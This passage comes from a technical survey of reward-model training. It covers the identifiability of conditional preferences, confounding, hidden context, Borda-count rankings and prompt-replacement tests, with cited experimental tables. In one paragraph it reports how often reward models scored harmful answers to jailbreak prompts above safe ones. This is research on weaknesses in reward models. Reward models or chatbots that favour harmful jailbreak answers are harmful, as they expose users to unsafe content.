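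Most comparisons in reward-model training data have no responses in common. A typical dataset has about half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in only one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. One comparison per response is too little to estimate a separate score for each response, so a reward model has to predict scores from features that responses share. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. A tester therefore needs to find training pairs with the same difference in attributes as the test pair, under the same kind of prompt, but doesn't need to find the exact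 test pair.

Sun and colleagues also argue that raters should compare responses to *different* prompts. These comparisons would help determine the offsets, but a conditional preference doesn't depend on them.

### What a choice rate measures

The data identify how strongly raters' choices favour a response, which may differ from how much better they would think it after careful study. Xing separates the two with a simple model. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value that a rater would see after taking everything relevant into account, and let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the actual choice. Then

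$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\beta \ge 0$ is how much attention the rater pays to the difference, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats.

If raters choose the longer explanation 80% of the time, $\ell$ is 1.39. That might be because the explanation is better ($\Delta = 1.39$, $\beta = 1$, $\eta = 0$), because long text looks thorough ($\Delta = 0$, $\eta = 1.39$), or because looking thorough outweighs a real defect ($\Delta = -1$, $\beta = 1$, $\eta = 2.39$). Xing proves that for any values of the responses and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice rates exactly. An even split is also ambiguous, because the two responses may be equally good or one may contain an error that raters rarely notice.

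An apparent change in preference between prompts can therefore be a change in attention. Raters might check a summary against a short source but skim a long technical explanation, much as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors in assertive responses. Telling a change in preference from a change in attention requires evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as careful expert review or, in Xing's case study of a perceptual task, response times and eye movements. The rest of this section treats the choices as the learning target.

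### Attributes that always occur together

Suppose that in every pair of a dataset, one response is correct and long while the other is incorrect and short, and that raters choose the correct, long response 88% of the time. The score gap is then 2. If correctness adds $a$ to the score and length adds $b$, the data show only that $a + b = 2$.

| Effect of correctness | Effect of length | Chance that the longer response wins when only length differs |
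|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% |

The effects in all three rows predict 88% for every pair in the dataset. The data can't even determine whether people prefer longer or shorter responses, because a length effect of $-1$ fits equally well if the other effect is 3, and it would give the longer response a 27% chance when the two differ only in length. A million more pairs of this kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

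A tester can detect this problem by making a table with a row for each training pair and a column for each effect of interest, where each entry is the difference between the two responses on that attribute. The table's rank, which any statistics package can compute, is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is lower than the number of columns, the data cannot separate all the effects. Here the columns for correctness and length are identical, so the rank is 1 for two effects. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses choices to infer how a user weighs up to 29 qualities of a response. It proves more generally that choices carry information about the weights only along directions that the observed differences in those qualities span. The number of comparisons alone therefore does not determine how uncertain the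 weights remain.

The same check works for conditional preferences if length gets a separate column for each kind of prompt:

| Pairs in the data | Correctness | Length in explanations | Length in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, correct and long against incorrect and short | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Summaries, correct and long against incorrect and short | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rank is 2, but there are three effects to estimate, so the comparisons cannot determine all of them. Suppose the observed gaps are 2 for explanations and 0.5 for summaries. If correctness has weight 0, the length effects are 2 and 0.5, and people prefer longer responses in both. If it has weight 1, the length effects are 1 and $-0.5$, and people prefer longer explanations but shorter summaries. The length effects differ by 1.5 in both cases, so we can identify an interaction from these data but cannot tell whether the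 preference reverses. Even the interaction is identifiable only if we assume that correctness has the same weight in explanations and summaries.

Adding pairs of equally correct explanations that differ only in length adds the row $(0, 1, 0)$ to the table and raises the rank to 3. The comparisons then also determine the effect of length in summaries, but again only if correctness counts equally in explanations and summaries. A tester who doubts this also needs pairs of equally correct summaries that differ only in length.

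Full-rank data may still contain too few informative pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect with UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI responses scored from 0 to 5 on qualities including truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following and labelled each pair accordingly. They then trained reward models on the text and labels, without the two scores. They used four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between how much the two responses differed in truthfulness and how much they differed in instruction following. They tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and separately on only pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

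| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, attributes in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by less than 2 points on the ordinary test and by almost 7 on conflicting pairs. Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation in training, so it is fairer to compare results down the last column than across the rows. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is the closest to ordinary data.

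When one response is better on both attributes, it scores higher under any positive weights. Only conflicting pairs, in which each response is better on one attribute, show how the attributes trade off, and positive correlation makes these pairs rarer. If the attribute differences are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 50% at $\rho = 0$, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability, because unlimited data would solve it. Their reward models were small networks on top of a fixed language model, and training the whole model might reduce the loss.

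### When most prompts are of one kind

Even when the data identify conditional preferences, a score that ignores the prompt can also lose them, because it follows the preference for the more common kind of prompt. If 80% of the pairs in the running example are explanations, the longer response wins $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the time overall. The score then learns a gap of $\ln(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$ for every prompt, instead of $+1.39$ for explanations and $-1.39$ for the other kind.

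| Agreement with raters' choices | Explanations | Summaries | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score blind to the prompt | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Score with both preferences | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Both scores always rank the longer explanation higher, so their accuracy on explanations is identical. On the full mixture their accuracy differs by 12 points, but this difference shrinks as summaries get rarer. If explanations made up 95% of the mixture, the blind score would be right 77% of the time, and a developer could easily attribute the 3-point shortfall to noisy raters.

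Checking calibration, or whether predicted percentages match actual ones, is more sensitive. The blind score predicts that the longer explanation wins 68% of the time when it actually wins 80%, so its average loss on explanations is 0.536, against 0.500 for the score with both preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends judging reward models by calibration and by how they behave in use, as well as by accuracy on new pairs. But poor calibration on explanations would not identify the cause, because a model that had learned both preferences but whose predictions were too close to 50% would show the same pattern.

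If the training data contain no summaries, identifiability fails because a fixed length bonus of 1.39 fits every pair exactly as well as a length preference that reverses for summaries. The tester should therefore count the summary pairs that differ in little besides length. With 100 independent choices and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, small enough to rule out an even split. With ten choices, it is about 13 points, which leaves some doubt.

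### When observed choices stand in for preferences

So far the raters have been interchangeable. In real datasets, the people who judge summaries may not be the people who judge explanations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar deal with this by treating each comparison like a small medical trial. The treatment is the prompt $x$ and the two responses $y$ and $y'$ that a rater sees, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Every rater has a potential outcome $L(x;y,y')$ for every comparison they might have seen, equal to 1 if they would choose $y$ and 0 if they would choose $y'$. The dataset contains only a few of these. Three conditions together allow an analyst to estimate the rest:

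- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the rater would make for exactly that prompt and pair.
- Unconfoundedness: what raters see is statistically independent of what they would choose, with no hidden factor that affects both.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Under these conditions, the average choice that people *would* make equals the average choice among those who saw the comparison:

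$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\, Y=y,\, Y'=y'].$$

Unconfoundedness often fails when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like detailed, technical answers. As an invented example, suppose experts choose the longer answer 80% of the time and everyone else 20%, whatever the prompt. If experts write 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the everyday ones, the longer answer wins 74% of the time on technical prompts and 26% on everyday ones. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favor longer answers on technical prompts and shorter ones on everyday prompts, although no rater's preference depends on the prompt. If equal numbers of experts and non-experts judged randomly assigned prompts, both figures would be 50%. A tester with rater IDs can check whether individual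 raters who judged both kinds of prompt chose differently on each.

Positivity is hopeless for raw text, since almost no response ever appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two conditions on attributes. Latent sufficiency means that a response's reward depends only on some list of attributes. Attributes of the prompt, such as the type of task, make up $Z^X$, and attributes of the response, such as correctness and length, make up $Z^T$ (with $Z'^T$ for the other response). Latent positivity means that every combination has some chance of occurring:

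$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z,\; Z'^T = z') < 1 \quad \text{for all } z^X, z, z'.$$

For the length example, this requires both short and long responses to each type of prompt, explanation and summary. Real data often come close to violating the condition. For example, work questions seldom get casual answers, and complete answers are seldom short. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model might still generalise correctly where they fail, but the data would not guarantee it.

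Their example of a preference that depends on the prompt uses conciseness $z$, with a separate curve $\beta(z-\gamma)^2$ for each task. The best level of conciseness, $\gamma$, is higher for summaries than for creative writing. Take $\beta = -1$ for both, with $\gamma = 4$ for summaries and $\gamma = 2$ for creative writing. The gap between a more concise response $z'$ and a less concise one $z$ is then

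$$-(z'-\gamma)^2 + (z-\gamma)^2 = (z'-z)(2\gamma - z - z'),$$

which is positive when the midpoint of the two responses is below $\gamma$. People prefer the more concise response in both tasks if the midpoint is below 2, and the less concise one in both if it is above 4. The preference reverses only for pairs with a midpoint between 2 and 4. A dataset in which every response rambles (say, levels 0 and 1) would show a preference for concise text in both tasks. It could have plenty of summaries, plenty of stories and plenty of variation in length, and still contain no pair where the reversal occurs.

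### Training with missing combinations

A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, in which preferences depend on a stated criterion, deliberately leaves out some combinations of prompt type and criterion. Raters chose the more helpful response in one part of HH-RLHF and the more harmless one in another. The two parts contain different types of prompt, so in the original data the prompt type perfectly predicts the criterion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had produced a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgments on prompts from the helpfulness part.

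Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 choices from this version. The share of matching choices, whose criterion was the one originally used for that prompt, ranged from 50% to 100%. They compared three reward models that all received the criterion as an input. The basic model processed it alongside the text. The two-headed model had a separate output for each criterion. The adversarial model also had two outputs, and it was penalized during training if the criterion could be inferred from its internal representation of the text.

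| Matching choices in training | Basic, mismatched test pairs | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matching test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

Without any mismatched choices in training, all three models do little better than chance on mismatched pairs. Yet the adversarial model's accuracy on matching pairs is as high in the bottom row as anywhere in the table. A developer who tested only on matching pairs would therefore have no reason to avoid the worst training set.

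Raising the share of mismatched choices from zero to 10% (3,000 pairs) improves the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs by 5.4 points, but the basic model's by only 1. A better design can therefore help a model learn more from a few informative pairs, but no design tested here made up for a complete lack of them. The labels on mismatched pairs are synthetic, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern down the columns.

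Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should collect data by generating pairs of responses that differ in one chosen factor, instead of relying on whatever users and chatbots happen to produce.

### What matched pairs add

In the table for the rank check, a matched pair has a single non-zero entry, so it measures one effect on its own. In CP-nets, the preference networks from the dinner example, matched pairs are called swaps. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) note in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* that people's preferences over swaps determine the whole network, so a tester can learn all of it by asking only about matched pairs.

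Swaps also make the computation easier. Checking whether a network agrees with a set of answers takes time proportional to the size of the problem if the answers concern swaps, but for arbitrary pairs it is NP-hard, meaning no fast method is known. Alanazi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, when each attribute depends on a limited number of others, a learner can efficiently find an approximately correct network from randomly chosen swaps, but not in general from arbitrary pairs.

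The number of swaps needed depends on how much conditionality the tester allows. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of swaps whose answers can come out in every possible combination. Within such a set, knowing some of the answers gives no help in predicting the rest, and the number of random examples needed for learning grows in proportion to its size. For $n$ attributes with two values each, Alanazi and colleagues prove:

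| What each attribute's preference may depend on | VC dimension | With 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $n$ | 10 |
| Up to $k$ other attributes | at least $2^k - 1 + (n-k)2^k$ | at least 19 for $k=1$, 35 for $k=2$ |
| Any number of others, without loops | $2^n - 1$ | 1,023 |

The last figure comes from putting the attributes in order and letting the preference on each depend on all the earlier ones. The first attribute then has one preference, the second has two (one for each value of the first), the third has four, and so on. Each preference can point either way regardless of the others, and there are $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$ of them.

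Choosing the questions well does not always reduce the number needed. Alanazi and colleagues prove that, for unrestricted networks without loops, even an ideal set of questions may have to include all $n2^{n-1}$ swaps, or 5,120 for ten attributes. This many are needed when a person's preference on each attribute does not depend on the other attributes. Suppose someone has answered 511 of the 512 length comparisons, preferring the shorter response each time, and has been just as consistent about everything else. The remaining answer could still go either way, because their preference about length might depend on all nine other attributes and reverse only in that one case.

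Matched pairs can't show that a preference never changes unless the tester first limits what the preference might depend on. If length preferences can depend only on whether the prompt asks for a summary and whether the responses are correct, four kinds of matched pair are enough to show whether people prefer the longer or shorter response in each case. Real raters disagree and make mistakes, so each kind needs many judgments.

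Choice rates on matched pairs also contain information that CP-nets don't use, which can determine how a long correct answer ranks against a short incorrect one. Suppose raters choose a short correct answer over a long correct one 60% of the time, and over a short incorrect one 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gaps are 0.41 and 2.20, so the long correct answer should score $2.20 - 0.41 = 1.79$ higher than the short incorrect one and beat it 86% of the time. In general, chains of matched pairs connect every combination of attributes to every other, so by Xing's result their choice rates determine all the gaps for a prompt. Collecting a few unmatched comparisons as well would test the Bradley–Terry assumption.

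### Raters and criteria the model never sees

All of this assumes that the reward model receives everything the preference depends on. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the model. The model receives the prompt but usually not the rater's identity. The criterion is also hidden when a developer merges data collected under different instructions.

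Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices gives lower scores to answers that mention the grant, although the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

More choices from the same users wouldn't help. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10. Including it then adds an average of $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$ units. If the 20% gain only 1 unit, the average is $-0.6$. When everyone picks what is better for them, 80% choose the response without the information in both cases, so the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from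 anonymous comparisons. They also show that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. The Pell Grant doesn't fit this case because people disagree about it far more than about most content.

What a reward model learns instead is a ranking by Borda count, named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fix a prompt, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

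$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the Borda count of $y$. The right side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data on all pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

A ranking by Borda count can contradict the majority. Xing describes a case with three responses in which, to the nearest percent, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but B has the higher Borda count, 64% to 60%, so the fitted score puts B first. Xing attributes such rates to uneven attention, but perfectly attentive raters with different preferences can produce them too. For example, 48% could rank the responses A, B, C, while 28% rank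 them B, C, A, 12% rank them B, A, C, and 12% rank them C, A, B. Without C in the data, the model would rank A above B. The learned gap between two responses can therefore depend on which other responses raters compared them with, even if the two are a matched pair. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which adding near-copies of a response to the data changes the scores of the others.

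Xing finds that human votes on Chatbot Arena contain a cyclic pattern too strong to be sampling noise, which no single score per chatbot can represent. But Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that when exactly one person judges each pair, the learned scores put a response first if it wins all its comparisons. They argue that developers usually collect data this way. The same holds if several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, since the scores then rank responses by how many comparisons they win. (In the example, A wins two, B one and C none.) With one judge per pair, however, a single vote decides each comparison, so if the judge is one of the 40% who prefer B to A, the data record a win for B.

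Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number, and learns a wide range where raters' choices conflict. They then compute

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average scores}}{\text{variance of the average scores} + \text{average variance within responses}},$$

the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. On HH-RLHF, one version of the model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The versions disagree about the level, so a single $r^2$ means little, but both fall clearly when the criterion becomes hidden.

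Hiding the criterion also affected which answers the reward models scored higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

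A low $r^2$ does not show which context is missing. It could be the criterion, the rater's expertise or carelessness. Developers who record who judged each pair, and under what instructions, can group the judgments by rater or instructions and compare the groups directly, provided that each group includes judgments of both explanations and summaries.

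## Testing whether the prompt changes the score gap

Even if the training data identify a conditional preference, the reward model may not have learned it. The easiest check, which requires no new human judgments, is to take two responses to the same prompt, replace the prompt, and see whether the gap between their scores changes. If a model scores responses without using the prompt, the gap cannot change.

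### How to run the test

1. Score both responses under their own prompt $x$ and compute the gap, $G = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$.
2. Replace the prompt with $x'$, leave both responses exactly as they are, and compute the new gap, $G' = r(x',y_1) - r(x',y_2)$.
3. Record the change, $G - G'$, and whether the sign reversed.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, with several replacement prompts for each, including some that only reword the original.

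Prompt offsets cancel within each gap, so they don't affect the result. In the length example, replacing the request for an explanation with the request for a summary changes the gap by about 2.77 if the model has learned both preferences, and by zero if it has a fixed length bonus.

The reworded prompts show how much the gap moves when it shouldn't. The spread of the changes matters as well as their average. If half the replacement prompts raise a gap by 2 and the other half lower it by 2, the average gap stays the same even though every replacement changed the gap.

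### Gaps that stay the same under random prompts

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model. They took response pairs from two of the datasets used to train it and recomputed the score gaps with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. On average, the response that scored higher under its own prompt outscored the other by about as much under a random one.

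They attribute this to the training objective. Most pairs of responses appear under only one prompt, so a model can lower its loss on every pair by learning which features of a *response* correlate with being chosen.

To measure how much of a gap comes from the responses alone, Mao and colleagues split it into a prompt-free part $d$, which is the same under every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the remainder. A few extreme scores can dominate an average, so the average gap over prompts, the obvious choice for $d$, can mislead. In their example, $y_1$ scores a million and $y_2$ scores 0 under 0.1% of prompts, while $y_1$ scores 0 and $y_2$ scores 1 under the rest. The average gap is about 999 in favour of $y_1$, although $y_2$ scores higher under 99.9% of prompts.

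They therefore average predicted choices, which can't go above 1. The prompt-free part is the number that, once subtracted from the gap under every prompt, leaves the two responses equally likely to win on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\sigma(G(x') - d)\big] = \tfrac12.$$

In the example, $d$ is now about 1 in favour of $y_2$. (They derive this condition from information theory, by requiring that the prompt-related part carry no information about which response the model prefers across prompts.)

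Raising $d$ always lowers the left-hand side, so only one value of $d$ solves the equation, and a binary search can find it. Suppose a model has learned both length preferences, three quarters of the prompts ask for explanations, and scores run from 0 to 5. Then $d$ must lie between $-5$ and 5. At the midpoint, $d = 0$, the longer response wins $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$ of the time. This is more than half, so $d$ must be above 0. The next midpoint, 2.5, gives 19%, so $d$ must be below 2.5. Continuing to halve the range gives $d \approx 0.84$.

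This model has a prompt-free preference for length of 0.84 even though it has learned exactly what raters want. With equal numbers of explanations and summaries, the prompt-free preference would be zero. It therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as the model, and a large value does not by itself mean the model has made a mistake.

The average should also give more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses. If a developer generated the responses with a chatbot it controls, it can directly compute how likely each prompt was to produce them. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. The prompt-free part of the gap then depends on $p$. If a pair has a gap of 2 under its own prompt and 0 under every other, the prompt-free part is 1 with $p = 0.5$ and 1.8 with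 $p = 0.9$. Setting $p = 0.9$ therefore attributes most of the gap to the responses alone, even though the gap depends entirely on the prompt.

### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they compute the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected response for a batch of pairs. They update the model only on pairs whose gap is below a threshold and put the others back for later, a limited number of times. They set the threshold by sorting the gaps into a low and a high cluster and smoothing the boundary between them over recent steps.

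If the prompt-free gap is large, the model already favours the chosen response under almost any prompt, and more training on that pair may strengthen a general bias. If the gap is negative, the model generally favours the rejected response, and training on the pair helps correct that bias.

They tested the method on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The comparison includes RRM, a method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data. The figures are averages over three training runs.

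| Training data | Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow | Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow | Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| SHP (preferences from Reddit) | Llama-3-8B | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| SHP (preferences from Reddit) | Mistral-7B | 55% | 58% | 64% |

The better reward models also chose better responses. When the reward model picked one of 32 answers from a chatbot, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 35.8% to 44.7%, compared with 41.1% for RRM.

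These gains are large, but they don't show that the models learned more conditional preferences, because RewardBench doesn't test whether a preference changes with the prompt. In a more relevant experiment, the researchers added reversed pairs to the training data. To make each pair, they appended "Give a response that is as short as possible" to the prompt if raters had chosen the longer response, or asked for the longest possible response if they had not, and then swapped the chosen and rejected labels. Ordinary training reached 52.0% accuracy on RewardBench with the original data alone and 46.4% with the mixture, while the new method reached 51.6% with the mixture.

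However, the researchers explain that their method prioritizes the original pairs, which are harder to learn than the reversed ones. The recovery may therefore come largely from training less on the reversed pairs. A test with length instructions would be needed to show whether the model had learned when to prefer a shorter response.

People prefer coherent text to gibberish under almost any prompt, and a good reward model should too. This is a problem for treating a strong prompt-free preference as prejudice, as Mao and colleagues do. Their method is more defensible as a way to keep easy cues like length from dominating training than as a rule that prompt-free gaps should be zero.

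### Scores that fall under the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a different prompt-replacement test, whose results look much better for reward models. They replaced the prompt and measured how far the score of each *individual response* fell. Their main tests used six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness.

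They scored each response with its own prompt, with a generic instruction such as "Please respond.", with four random wrong prompts, with three related prompts that asked for something else, and with three paraphrases of its own prompt. The table gives changes in units of the original scores' standard deviation. Match accuracy is the share of responses that scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the four random ones, which would be 20% by chance.

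| Reward model | Drop, random prompts | Match accuracy | Drop, related tasks | Average shift, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 | 0.12 |

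Although the paraphrase column counts shifts in either direction, a wrong prompt moves scores far more than a reworded one. When the researchers attached the same polite reply to every prompt, the original prompt won only 19% to 21% of the time, so the models were not just giving some prompts higher scores than others.

On the older HelpSteer dataset, replacing the prompt with the generic instruction also weakened the correlation between the average score of a prompt's responses and their average human rating. The correlation fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between $-0.03$ and 0.15.

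Formatting can distort these results. Reward models take the conversation in a fixed template. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, leaving out the marker that closes the text reduced the drop from 3.16 to 0.51. A tester who gets the template wrong could easily conclude that a model ignores the prompt.

### Why both results can hold

A wrong prompt can lower both scores by the same amount, which leaves the gap unchanged. For example, a reward model might give 5 points to any response on the right topic and 2 more to the longer response in a pair. Under their own prompt, the long response scores 7 and the short one 5. Under an unrelated prompt, they score 2 and 0. Match accuracy is perfect, but the gap is 2 under both prompts. If the replacement prompt asks for a summary on the same topic, both responses keep their 5 points and the model still prefers the longer one. High match accuracy therefore shows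 that a model can recognise relevance, but doesn't show whether it has learned that people want shorter summaries.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also examined the gap more directly by estimating how strongly score differences between responses to the same prompt followed differences in their human ratings. A positive slope means that responses with better ratings tend to score higher. The ratings always refer to the original prompt.

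| Reward model, on HelpSteer | Slope, own prompt | Slope, random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The prompt affects the gaps of all six models, and for three of them, the responses people liked more tended to score lower under a random prompt than the ones people liked less. This may be because a good response is more specific to its own question, so it fits a different one worse. On HelpSteer2 the slopes stayed positive, but most shrank a lot. The exception was Tulu-3, whose slope fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. It also had the smallest score drop, so it may rely more than the others on the response alone.

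These findings are consistent with the result for QRM-Llama3-8B, which is a different model tested on its own training data. The slopes also measure only the part of the gap that follows human ratings, and other parts might stay the same when the prompt changes. But it would be wrong to conclude from QRM-Llama3-8B that reward models in general have gaps that don't depend on the prompt.

The shared drop still matters to developers who filter responses from many prompts at once, because a model can pass every test based on gaps and still be a poor choice for this kind of filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of a small model with and without a loss term that pushed the average score for each prompt towards its average human rating. The version without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%). But when each version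 selected the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.23 out of 4 without the term and 3.35 with it, compared with 2.85 for a random selection. Subtracting an estimated average score for each prompt leaves every gap unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for the six main models.

### When neither response answers the prompt

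Mao and colleagues defend random replacement prompts as "also meaningful queries", which they are, but the two responses usually don't answer them. If someone asks about taxes and gets two soup recipes, it is unclear which recipe should score higher. Raters might choose at random, which would make the correct gap zero. They might prefer the better-written recipe, in which case the original gap could be about right, or the shorter one because it wastes less time.

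Without human choices on such pairs, an unchanged gap is weak evidence that a model has failed to learn conditional preferences. A model that had learned all of them could still score responses by general writing quality when both are off topic. For the same reason, the negative slopes on HelpSteer are hard to count as evidence for or against those models.

Random prompts can still show that the model's score depends on more than the response, if the gap changes by clearly more than it does under paraphrases. They are also useful for pairs where raters gave a reason that depends on the prompt, because an unchanged gap is more suspicious there. For example, if the user asked for a vegan soup and only one of the recipes is vegan, that advantage should disappear when the prompt is replaced with a question about taxes. If the gap stays the same, the model was probably rewarding something else.

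### Choosing replacement prompts

Removing the prompt is a poor alternative. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Deleting the problem changed the scores least, pairing the solution with a different problem changed them more, and putting random numbers into the original problem changed them most. When the models chose the best of 16 solutions, deleting the problem lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 66.5% to 66.1%. Average accuracy without any selection was 64.4%.

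Xu and colleagues conclude that these models' scores depend more on consistency than on an understanding of the problem. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, so a model can often reconstruct a missing problem from the solution. A prompt that contradicts the solution is harder to overlook. But putting random numbers in the prompt will usually make every solution wrong, which again leaves no correct order. Choosing numbers that make the rejected solution correct is better.

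Searching a dataset for a similar prompt doesn't work very well. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found drops of 3.04 to 3.09 with the most similar prompts, nearly the same as the 3.16 with random ones. Prompts written for the purpose fit the responses better. When the replacement contained only part of the original question, the drop was between 0.70 and 1.29 across the six models. The responses are still mostly relevant to such a prompt, and people can sensibly compare them.

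Suppose the pair consists of a long and a short answer to "Why is the sky blue?", equally correct and clear, and raters prefer the long one. The replacement prompts could be:

| Kind of replacement | Example | What the gap should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What makes the sky look blue?" | Stay the same |
| Unrelated | "How do I file my taxes?" | Unclear |
| Same topic | "Why are sunsets red?" | Grow if only the long answer covers sunsets |
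| Related task | "Write a caption for a museum display on why the sky is blue." | Probably reverse, but raters should confirm it |
| Opposite requirement | "Why is the sky blue? Answer in one sentence." | Reverse, if only the short answer is one sentence |

The last three rows are the informative ones because at least one response still addresses the prompt and we have reason to expect a particular change. Same-topic prompts mainly test relevance, so they work best when one response covers the new question and the other doesn't. Prompts with an opposite requirement give the clearest prediction, and tests in which the right answer is known to flip are built on them. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a way to produce such prompts in bulk. A language model reads four responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, when the responses define armed robbery, the model writes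 a request for a precise legal definition to suit a terse, formal response, and a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop to suit a casual, wordy one.

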